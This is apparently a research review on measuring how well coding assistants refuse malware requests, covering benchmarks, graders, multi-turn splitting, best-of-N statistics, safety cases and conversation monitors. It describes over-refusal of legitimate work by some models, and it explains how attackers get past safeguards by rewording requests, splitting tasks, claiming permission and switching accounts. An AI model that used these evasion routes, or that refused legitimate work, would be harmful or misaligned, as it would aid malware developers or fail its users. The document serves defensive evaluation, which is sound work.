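| The assistant complied | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| The output was harmful | 58% | 71% | 74% |
| The harmful code had no syntax errors | 52% | 26% | 60% |
| The harmful code ran without errors | 27% | 4% | 31% |

With an empty folder, the attacker succeeded 61 percent of the time if the assistant only had to agree to help, and 27 percent of the time if the code had to run. The grading also affects which situation looks most dangerous. The single unfinished file was riskier than the empty folder when judged by harmful output, but much safer when judged by working code.

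Safeguards explain little of this difference. In about half of the single-file runs, the assistant failed at least once to make an edit, often because it couldn't find where the missing code belonged. A programmer could paste the code in by hand, so the 4 percent understates what a skilled attacker would get. The 71 percent probably overstates what a novice would get. Which grade is more useful depends on the kind of attacker the researchers have in mind.

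Even the strictest grade doesn't show whether the malware works. A program can finish without an error and still not do what the attacker wanted. It can also work on a real target but fail in an isolated test environment because it needs a network connection or particular permissions.

A score can also change because researchers mix requests for code with requests for information. Young and Moody (2026) argue in *Code as a Weapon* for scoring the two separately, since a person still has to turn information into a program. They combined 6,675 requests from eight test sets and found that 4,748 were for code and 1,923 were for information.

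*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review by Young and Moody, mentions their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models. Every model refused requests for knowledge more often than matched requests for code, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. If that result holds up, adding more questions about how malware works to a test would raise a model's measured refusal rate without making it less willing to write malware.

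### How reliable are the graders?

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually have another model grade them. Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to label 5,203 answers, then checked 269 by hand. The model and the human reviewers agreed on 237 of these, or 88 percent. (The paper gives a weighted accuracy of 96.2 percent.)

ChatGPT-4 correctly labelled all 60 refusals in the sample and wrongly labelled five other answers as refusals. It did much worse with unclear answers, labelling 27 out of 38 as harmful. The refusal rate from this grader is therefore more trustworthy than the attack success rate, which counts some useless answers as successful attacks.

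Saha and colleagues got better agreement when they checked 100 outputs by hand, differing from their automated grader on only three. But the reviewers had designed the grading themselves, so outside reviewers might have disagreed more.

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen test sets for malicious code and found none that reported a standard measure of agreement between raters on the refusal labels. They measured agreement for their own collection, where at least four of five models gave the same label to 95 percent of the requests. However, those labels recorded whether a request asked for code or knowledge, which is probably easier to judge than whether an answer is harmful. One of the five models also refused to label 123 of the requests because of its own safeguards.

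### Early benchmarks

Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) was an early attempt to automate the whole process. It had 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, 100 in each of ten categories from the ATT&CK catalogue. The researchers generated three answers to each request and automatically searched them for phrases that indicated a refusal. They then used one Llama model to describe what the remaining answers could mean for an attack, and another to classify those answers as malicious or not. The score was the share of all answers classified as malicious, so it was closer to an attack success rate than a refusal rate.

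RMCBench followed in 2024 with 473 requests specifically for malicious code. The eleven models tested refused 28.7 percent on average. They refused 60.8 percent of requests that used openly malicious terms, but 28.4 percent of those that avoided such terms and described what the program should do. They refused 11.5 percent of requests that included malicious code to complete or translate. The overall average therefore depends partly on how many requests of each kind the benchmark includes.

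*RedCode* (2024) had 4,050 tests of whether a coding assistant would run risky code and 160 requests for harmful programs. Scripts checked what the assistant had done inside an isolated environment, while language models and VirusTotal assessed the programs it wrote. According to Young and Moody's review, more capable models such as GPT-4 produced more effective harmful software. A refusal rate would not show this, because two models that refuse equally often can differ greatly in how much their other answers help an attacker.

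The thirteen test sets in the review range from 100 to 12,662 requests and define their categories differently, so Young and Moody did not average the scores across them. Of the thirteen, only MOCHA spreads a malicious task over several turns of a conversation.

### MOCHA: splitting the task across a conversation

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) began with 13 categories of malware and 387 short phrases describing variations on them. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn each phrase into one to five malicious requests, for a total of 1,821 single-turn requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether these were malicious and rejected only one. The researchers also read more than 100 themselves.

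DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote the requests to get past safeguards, producing another 5,430 single-turn requests. For the multi-turn part, the model divided each malicious request into two to five subtasks that looked as harmless as possible on their own. This produced 3,601 conversations, with each turn labeled for how suspicious the conversation had become by that point.

About half of the multi-turn conversations also used jailbreak wording, so comparing the single-turn and multi-turn results doesn't isolate the effect of splitting a request across turns. A model wrote all the conversations in advance, so they may not resemble how a malware developer would divide a project.

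Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models, including seven closed models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used two sets of 200 prompts. One covered the range of malware categories, and the other contained only logic bombs, malicious programs that wait for a particular event before acting. The table gives the refusal rates, which Zhou and colleagues call rejection rates, for six of the models.

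| Model | Mixed malware | Logic bombs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 66.0% | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% | 38.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.5% | 40.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.5% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| StableCode-3B | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Nova Pro had the highest average of all 20 models and StableCode-3B the lowest. These are older models, so the rates don't describe the assistants people use now.

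Most models did fairly well on the original malicious requests, but much worse on the rewritten ones and the conversations. The refusal rate fell by 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 45 points for GPT-4o between single-turn jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. These drops were among the largest, so they aren't typical of the 20 models. The refusal rate also can't fall as far for a model that rarely refuses anything.

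The grading was strict and counted any code or explanation that could help with the malicious task as a successful attack, even if the answer was incomplete. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined the harmful part and helped only with the rest. OpenAI wants its models to give partial refusals to some dual-use requests, and a strict grader could count these as failures.

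A correct refusal is also harder to define in a conversation. Zhou and colleagues want a model to help while the conversation is harmless and stop once the malicious purpose becomes clear. A single refusal rate doesn't show how much useful code the model wrote before it stopped.

### What fine-tuning gained and what it cost

Zhou and colleagues also used MOCHA to train nine open-weight models to refuse more often. They trained the models with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training data combined 10,084 MOCHA examples with about 10,000 ordinary programming tasks, so that the models wouldn't lose their coding ability.

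On MOCHA's mixed malware set, the nine models' average refusal rate rose from 27.5 to 55.2 percent after training. On logic bombs, which the researchers had left out of the training data, it rose from 17 to 40 percent. The training therefore helped with an unfamiliar category, but the models still failed to refuse most of those prompts.

The paper's summary claims an increase of up to 32.4 percent on other researchers' test sets. This figure is meant to be the average gain on a small set called MaliciousGPT, in percentage points rather than as a relative increase, but it seems to contain an arithmetic error. The paper lists results for nine models, whose gains on MaliciousGPT average 25.2 points. Dividing the total by seven instead of nine gives 32.4.

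The corrected average refusal rate still rose substantially, from 58.5 to 83.7 percent, a relative increase of about 43 percent. The gain varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 62.2 points, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which already refused 95.6 percent of requests, gained nothing.

The models' coding ability fell slightly, by about 0.9 points on average. Zhou and colleagues measured this with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of programming exercises scored by whether a model's first solution passes the tests. Eight of the nine models lost between 0.5 and 3.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.3.

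The experiment shows that fine-tuning can increase refusals without much damage to ordinary programming ability, but not whether the models also began to refuse legitimate security work. These exercises have little to do with security, so a model could keep its full score on HumanEval+ and still refuse every request from a malware analyst.

### When the model becomes a coding assistant

A model may refuse a request in a chat but carry it out when it runs inside a coding assistant. Saha and colleagues compared seven models with and without the coding assistant OpenHands, using openly malicious requests and an empty folder. The average attack success rate rose from about 31 percent for the models alone to 45 percent with OpenHands. The paper reports a 1.6-fold increase because it averages the seven models' individual ratios.

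The researchers found that models often refused at first, then complied during later planning and tool use. A grader that read only the first answer would have counted these cases as refusals.

GPT-4.1 was the exception, and its attack success rate fell from 34 to 15 percent. It often responded with a request for clarification, and because the automated test could not reply, the model produced no code. A real attacker could have answered, so GPT-4.1 may have looked safer in the test than it would be in use.

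The Alan Turing Institute's study of GitHub Copilot found that 8 of 816 harmful requests succeeded when the researchers asked directly, but all 816 succeeded within a longer coding session (reported in Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code*).

Eight out of 816 is about 1 percent. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.5 to 1.9 percent. But the researchers used the same 204 prompts on four models, and a prompt that gets past one model may be more likely to get past another. If all four models always gave the same result, there would be only 204 independent trials, and the interval would widen to about 0.3 to 3.5 percent.

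Even the wider interval is far below 100 percent, so chance can't explain the difference between the two conditions. The study is strong evidence that assistants that refuse a direct request may not refuse it in a coding session. It is weaker evidence about how often assistants would write malicious programs, because many of the prompts did not concern malware.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish their own refusal results in system cards. These results can depend on whether a test uses the actual product. According to the press report *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in Anthropic's test of agentic coding, but did worse in a separate test in Claude Code that included requests for malware.

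Even with a perfect score on 150 requests, a model's true failure rate could be as high as about 2.5 percent, if the requests were an independent random sample. Once a model passes every request, the test can't be used to measure whether a later model is better. This may be why the contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes the Claude Code test but not the separate agentic coding test.

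Anthropic's later Claude Code tests report harmful and legitimate requests side by side. Extracts from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, on a web page titled *Claude Code*, give these results:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Success on dual-use and benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% |

Mythos Preview failed to refuse about 3 percent of malicious requests, compared with 19 percent for Sonnet 4.6. But it also failed about 7 percent of the other tasks, compared with 2.5 percent for Sonnet 4.6, though some of those failures may not have been refusals. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic gave only Sonnet 4.6 a "FileTool reminder".

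Claude Sonnet 5 shows a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code the model refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused too many legitimate ones.

In its safety overview, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The claim covers challenging requests in general, so it doesn't establish that both improvements hold for malicious code. It also can't be checked against Anthropic's figures, because the companies used different requests and settings.

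A model's refusal rate can also depend on the account and product used to test it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A test from an ordinary account would not measure this stricter behaviour. Anthropic found that the standing instructions in its claude.ai chat product improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the API without them. API tests without those instructions may therefore understate the chat product's safety.

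### What a single-request score supports

A single-request score is good evidence of how often a model, in a particular setup, declined a particular set of requests. It can also support a comparison between two models if the researchers used the same requests, settings and grader for both, and if the difference in scores is too large to be easily explained by chance. With 200 independent requests, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, not counting grading mistakes.

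We learn more about a safeguard from a low refusal score than from a high one. If a model answers most openly malicious requests, its trained refusals provide little protection, because attackers don't need to split up their projects or lie about their purpose. A high score shows only that the most direct approach usually fails. In MOCHA, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had the highest average refusal rate among the open models, but also the largest reported drop when the task was spread across a conversation.

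The score also doesn't measure what share of malware developers a product would stop. Test sets contain many openly malicious requests, which the attackers in the recovered logs seldom made. And a test that sends each request once doesn't account for people who try again after a refusal.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure uplift. To measure how much a split project helps an attacker, researchers would have to assess everything the attacker has at the end, including the code the assistant supplied before it refused.

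## How should a test represent an attacker who adapts?

In the recorded cases, attackers repeated requests after a refusal, opened new sessions, claimed to have permission and sometimes moved to new accounts. To represent this behaviour, a test should measure whether a tester can finish a whole project within a fixed number of attempts, sessions and accounts.

### Testing a project on the real product

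The tester should set limits on the simulated attacker in advance, for example 60 requests in up to six sessions over a week, from two accounts. Without limits, almost any safeguard might eventually fail, and the result would be a poor guide to how the safeguard performs against attackers with limited time. A test that used only one account would not represent developers like the one behind ScopeCreep, who used a new account for every conversation.

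The test should also run on the product that customers use, with all its safeguards switched on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into those that stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep the user out altogether, and those that keep the other two effective over time. A test of the model alone covers only part of the first group. A report from the research organization GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, finds that current evaluations mostly have this gap and don't fully cover access controls or monitoring after release. It recommends a separate result for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Tests of coding assistants should report separate results for the same reason.

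*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes close to this. One model divides a harmful task into phases, and another plays a user who pursues them in conversation with an AI agent that can use software tools. After each answer, two automated judges check whether the agent refused and whether it completed the phase. The simulated user can try up to ten plans of up to ten turns each. The table shows how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, as an average score out of 100.

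| Model | Single prompt | Up to 5 plans | Up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

The staged attacks did better against every model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the task. The single prompt apparently got one try, while the staged score is the best result from several plans. A fair comparison would give the single prompt the same number of tries. Talokar and colleagues also ran the legitimate tasks only as single prompts, so their test can't show whether safeguards interrupt legitimate work done in stages. They tested general tool-using agents rather than coding assistants, and they didn't measure account enforcement.

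### Why one attempt misleads

If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. So a safeguard that stops 99 percent of single attempts could still fail against more than a third of attackers who try 50 times.

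Real attempts are rarely independent, though. The 1 percent may be an average over requests with very different success rates. At the extreme, an assistant might always help with one request in a hundred and never with the other 99, so 50 attempts at the same request would be no more likely to succeed than one.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the cases in between. It assumes that each request has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When the number of attempts, N, is large, the share of requests on which the attacker has still failed is roughly a constant times N^−α. If α is small, many requests have a chance close to zero, so the attacker's success rate rises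 slowly with further attempts. The next table applies the model to an invented example in which the average chance per attempt is always 1 percent.

| How the chances vary between requests | Success within 50 attempts | Success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 39% | Almost 100% |
| Chances vary widely (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 17% | 37% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

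A single-attempt test would give the same result in all three cases. It can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that succeeded less often on the first attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth.

Testers don't have to make all 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 per request. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points and their introduction gives 1.25, but both are far below a simpler method's error of 12.04 points. The prediction assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful on a real product. An attacker may learn from a refusal and word the next request better. The provider may also notice the repeated attempts and ban the account. In the first row of the table, if the provider stopped every account after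 ten attempts, an attacker with one account would succeed about 10 percent of the time, but an attacker with five accounts would succeed 39 percent of the time.

For this reason, a tester should run the whole sequence of attempts on the product instead of calculating the result from single requests. The formula can still help decide how large a budget to allow.

### What to record besides refusals

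In the denial-of-service case, the user had the basic tool before the model began to object. A test can capture this by recording how much of the project the assistant delivered before it first refused:

delivery before refusal = value of the parts delivered before the first refusal ÷ value of all the parts

Before the test, experts should assign each part a value based on how much work it would save the attacker. Counting the parts equally would be misleading if one of them contained most of the difficulty. An incomplete part can earn partial credit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests scoring each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards.

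The tester also needs to check whether the finished parts work together. Talokar and colleagues found that some agents completed the phases of a task in words, without taking the required actions. When they told the simulated user which tools GPT-5.1 had, the share of tasks in which the model completed every phase fell from 49.8 to 38.6 percent, while its score for actions taken rose from 31.4 to 36.7. Both changes could be due to chance, but they illustrate why a tester needs both measures.

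A test can also measure how often an unverified claim of permission turns a refusal into help. An assistant may answer a repeated request even if the user adds nothing, so after a refusal the tester should repeat the request with the claim in one copy of the session and without it in another. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the claim. Claims that the project's own files contradict, as in the bulk mailer's case, are also worth testing.

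Refusal persistence is the share of refused requests that the assistant refuses again in a new session with the same project files. The tester should measure it on both the original account and a new one. If the refusals recur only on the original account, they probably depend on that account's history, and an attacker could avoid them by opening a new account.

Finally, the tester should record how long the provider takes to stop the account, in both hours and requests, and how much of the project the attacker has completed by then. Some accounts will still be active when the test ends, and leaving them out of the average would make enforcement look faster than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has recovered, avoids this error by counting each unfinished case as lasting at least as long as it was observed.

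Talokar and colleagues measure how early an attack first succeeds by adding up the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded after the first plan, after the second, and so on. Suppose an attacker has ten plans for each task and eventually succeeds on 40 percent of tasks against each of two assistants. If those successes always come with the first plan against one assistant and with the tenth against the other, the total is 4.0 for the first assistant and 0.4 for the second.

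### A worked design

Suppose a team tests a coding assistant with 40 harmless stand-ins for malicious projects and 40 matched legitimate projects. A stand-in has the stated purpose and structure of a malicious project, but its harmful functions do nothing outside a marked test machine. Each legitimate project needs similar code for a lawful purpose. For example, a backup program needs the same encryption as ransomware. Matching the projects makes it less likely that the assistant refuses one group more often only because of its technical subject.

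The team runs every project in two forms, making 160 runs in total. In the direct form, the tester states the purpose at the start and asks for the whole program. In the staged form, the tester begins with a plan and asks for the parts separately. Both forms have the same budget of 60 requests, six sessions and two accounts, and the same rules for responding to a refusal. The results below are invented.

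| Result | Malicious, direct | Malicious, staged | Legitimate, direct | Legitimate, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one refusal | 36 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Average delivery before the first refusal | 12% | 70% | 93% | 95% |
| Projects finished within the budget | 12 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Refusals reversed by repeating the request | 4 of 36 | 3 of 22 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
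| Refusals reversed by an unverified claim | 12 of 36 | 11 of 22 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Refusals that recurred in a new session | 30 of 36 | 14 of 22 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| First account stopped within the budget | 18 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

For runs without a refusal, the second row counts everything the assistant delivered.

The assistant refused at some point in 90 percent of the direct malicious runs, but the testers still finished 30 percent of those projects because some refusals didn't last. In the staged form, they finished 65 percent, and the assistant had delivered 70 percent of the average project before it first refused or the run ended.

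The two malicious columns use the same 40 projects, so the team should compare them project by project. If the testers finished nine projects in both forms, 17 only in the staged form and three only in the direct form, staging raised the completion rate by 35 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 54 points. Staging clearly helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. Treating the 80 malicious runs as unrelated projects would misstate that uncertainty.

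An unverified claim reversed 12 of the 36 refusals in the direct form. Repeating the request without the claim reversed four, so the claim itself accounts for about eight. The claim also reversed most of the few refusals of legitimate projects, where it was true, so a provider that ignored all such claims would refuse more legitimate projects.

If a new version of the product cut finished malicious projects to ten but also cut finished legitimate ones to 20, the provider would have to decide whether the extra protection justified the loss of legitimate work. With 40 projects, the test can detect a drop this large but not a small change, because four refusals out of 40 are consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent.

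Even if the testers finished none of the 40 staged projects, the true completion rate could be as high as about 9 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that a test result can change a reasonable person's belief. Applying the basic idea here, zero successes in 40 projects would be strong evidence against a 10 percent success rate, because that result is about 68 times as likely if attackers never succeed as if they succeed 10 percent of the time. It would be almost no evidence against a 0.1 percent rate, because the ratio is then only 1.04. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

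### From effort to risk

To decide whether a product is safe enough to release, a provider needs to know how many attackers would make the effort needed to defeat its safeguards, and how much damage they would do. A completion rate doesn't measure either of these. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes measuring a safeguard's effectiveness by the effort required to defeat it, and setting a threshold for that effort.

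A safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use, connects this effort to a decision. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between a case that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm and a case that safeguards adequately control a model that has that ability. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote an example of the second kind for an imaginary developer.

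In their example, experts first assemble harmful requests that represent the route to a particular harm. Red team members then try to get the assistant to answer these requests, and the developer draws a curve for each member showing how many requests were fulfilled after a given number of hours of work. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long real attackers would need.

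Account bans would make this test slow and erratic, because testers would keep losing access. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open and tell testers when the provider would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the tester's effort for each ban. If a tester would have lost five accounts and each takes two days to replace, the developer adds ten days. Experts estimate the time for illegal ways of getting accounts, which the team can't try.

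This effort goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. In simplified form, the expected damage per year is:

risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The safeguards reduce the chance of success by making each attempt take longer, so some attackers give up before they succeed. If an attacker makes Q useful requests a day, an attempt that needs r requests takes r ÷ Q days without safeguards and r ÷ Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. An attacker who doesn't give up has the same chance of success as before but takes longer to reach it.

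For example, suppose a project needs 60 requests at two a day, and getting past the safeguards takes another 45 days. The project would then take 30 days with an unguarded assistant and 75 with a guarded one. Suppose it would take 120 days without this assistant, and that anyone who persists long enough succeeds. If 40 percent of attackers would persist for 30 days, 5 percent for 75 days and 1 percent for 120 days, then out of 100 attempts a year, 40 would succeed with the unguarded assistant, 5 with the guarded one and 1 without this assistant. The unguarded assistant would therefore add 39 successful attacks a year, and the guarded one would add 4.

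These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If 15 percent of attackers, rather than 5 percent, would persist for 75 days, the guarded assistant would add 14 successes instead of four. A provider would probably struggle to estimate reliably how long malware developers persist, since those who give up leave few records. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would lead to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

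An attacker who can't use one assistant may switch to another, as the Spanish-speaking user in the Talos logs did. The baseline should therefore be the time the attacker would need with any other available model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that reports on red-team exercises rarely compare the results with what people could do using ordinary tools, and that the exercises usually end as soon as the model produces harmful text. Running a few of the 40 stand-ins with people who don't have the assistant would provide a rough baseline.

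The example also fits malware less well than the slow, large-scale harms it was written for. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000. They propose that the AI developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In their simulation, risk passes the acceptable level three months after someone discovers a universal jailbreak, so a month is fast enough. But the second version of VoidLink apparently took about a week to develop, and its developer was not a novice. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet cover harms that happen quickly.

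They also point out that a broad category like malware includes many routes to harm, so no set of requests will cover them all. They suggest testing malware tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the more obviously harmful ones. The developer would still need evidence for this assumption.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, have since measured an attacker's effort in dollars. They tested current models in June and July with automatically assembled jailbreaks, and estimated what an attacker would pay to find one that worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a subject area. For cybersecurity, the estimate was $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they gave a lower bound of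 $14,200 for each.

The lower bound depends on how many jailbreaks the researchers tried, so it doesn't mean the two models are equally secure. The estimates also assume an attacker who tries each jailbreak on eight requests and continues only with the promising ones. An attacker who tested every jailbreak fully would pay $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten successful jailbreaks that vary one idea reveal less weakness than ten that use different ideas.

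This measure is useful for comparing models, but it covers only the price of model usage for someone who already has the researchers' tools. It leaves out the attacker's own time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. The tests also used fixed attacks in a chat setting, so they don't measure the cost of completing a software project with a coding assistant.

### How strong should the simulated attacker be?

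The result of a test with a simulated attacker depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. Talokar and colleagues also tried an older attack method designed for chatbots, with up to five plans per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.2 out of 100 for harmful actions against this method and 28.0 against their own. Someone who had run only the older method would have thought the model much safer.

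Human skill can make just as much difference. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random and had an experienced tester design another 500 from the same components. Six percent of the random jailbreaks worked broadly against Grok 4.5 in at least one subject area, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2 and 46 percent. No jailbreak in either set worked broadly against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the expert changed the estimated risk much more than the ranking of the models.

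A simulated attacker can also be too strong. Clymer and colleagues let their testers fulfil the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. This freedom makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid underestimating the risk, but it could lead a provider to add restrictions that mostly affect legitimate users. Kaur's argument also implies that a simulated attacker who defeats every product can't help anyone choose between them, because a test provides evidence only if good and bad safeguards would produce different results.

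It is probably best to test with more than one kind of attacker and report the results for each separately. One could be a novice who follows the assistant's suggestions and retries a few times, and another could be an experienced programmer who can split the project into parts and fix the code. The recorded cases include both kinds. Providers could then compare the simulated attackers with the users whose accounts they ban, for example by checking how often each group retries after a refusal.

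Human testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend bonuses for defeating the safeguards. They advise against using testers who own shares in the company, because a successful attack could delay a release.

### Leaked tests and dangerous outputs

If a developer trains a model on the test projects, the model may learn to refuse those projects without becoming safer in general. Clymer and colleagues therefore want to withhold the requests, and the method of producing them, from the team that builds the safeguards. An outside organization could keep this material and write some new projects for each round. If a model did much better on the old projects than on equally difficult new ones, the old ones would probably have leaked.

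Secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to check the results, but publishing everything could help attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests that the public version could include overall results, system versions, broad categories of attack, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitized examples. Timm and colleagues gave their full report to the AI companies before publishing a redacted version, and they offer the full report on request to governments and established security researchers. The results of a test of coding assistants could be released the same way, with the project files available only to people who need to verify the scores.

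Others should also be able to check the grading. For cybersecurity requests, the automated graders used by Timm and colleagues missed five of the 44 successful attacks that human reviewers identified, but marked none of the 92 failed attacks as successful, so their count of successful attacks is probably a little low. A software project would be harder to grade because someone would have to check whether the program works.

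The most serious objection to a realistic test is that it may itself produce working malware. Harmless stand-ins reduce this danger, but an assistant might treat them more leniently than real malware, and the test would then overstate the risk. The assistant might also recognize a test project and refuse more often than usual. Clymer and colleagues accept stand-ins only if the developer can justify them, for example by showing that its training teaches the model to refuse them as thoroughly as real requests. A small comparison with real malicious projects could provide further evidence, but only a specialized laboratory working with the provider should attempt it.

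Even with stand-ins, the assistant may write more than the tester asked for, including a working version of a function that the team meant to leave inert. The team should run all the code on isolated machines without access to outside networks, let only the graders see it, and delete it after recording the scores. It should also agree in advance on when to stop a run, since a grader can often tell that an assistant would have completed a dangerous part without letting it finish.

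The provider's logs will contain the same code, so the team needs an agreement with the provider about who may read and keep those logs. But the staff who review suspicious accounts shouldn't know which accounts belong to the test. Otherwise they might stop those accounts sooner than they would a real attacker's, or leave them alone.

SecureBio, which assesses models before release, asks for two versions of each model: one as close as possible to the final product and one without safety filters or safety training. The second version shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. In malware testing, that version would also be the more likely to produce something dangerous, so the team should use it only for the few projects that need the comparison.

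## Can monitoring sessions and accounts catch tasks that are split up?

Monitoring can catch many split tasks if all the requests come from one session or account. It does much worse when an attacker spreads the requests over accounts that the provider can't connect. A provider also can't monitor what the attacker does with another company's model. Safeguards that cover more activity can catch more forms of splitting, but they require the provider to keep and compare more of its users' work.

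### Monitors that read a conversation as it grows

A sequential monitor is a separate model that rereads the conversation after each new message and scores how suspicious it has become. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can block the conversation or send it for review. A harmless-looking request can therefore push the score past the threshold because of what the user asked for earlier. Training an assistant to refuse more often in long conversations, as in the MOCHA experiment, also relies on the messages in the conversation.

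*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested such monitors on 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset that divides harmful tasks for AI agents into ordinary-looking requests. A Gemma model played the agent and simulated its tools. Each harmful task had between three and thirteen requests. In a harder version, the researchers mixed unrelated harmless requests into the harmful conversations.

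The table shows how several monitors performed when each could flag up to 10 percent of the harmless conversations. Gemma was also the monitor here. A flag counted as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall goal.

| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations caught | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
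| The tasks together, from the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

A monitor that saw only the current message caught 78 percent of the attacks, and one that read the whole conversation caught about 96 percent. Since a single message was usually enough to catch the attack, many of these tasks can't have been very well hidden. A malware project in which every part resembles ordinary code would probably be harder to catch.

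Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. In one conversation, the agent committed at message 25 to sending a phishing email and sent off the stolen data at message 68, so only a flag between those points counted as well timed. A flag at message 10 would also have stopped the attack, but a monitor that flags early preparation may also flag the same preparation in legitimate work. The scoring also exaggerates the problem, because the monitor that judged the tasks together often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful message. After Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, its timing was comparable to that of the monitor that judged actions.

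Allowing 10 percent false alarms is a more serious limitation. If one conversation in 10,000 were malicious, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The researchers also used the test conversations to choose the thresholds for the timing scores. When they set the thresholds on separate conversations, the scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

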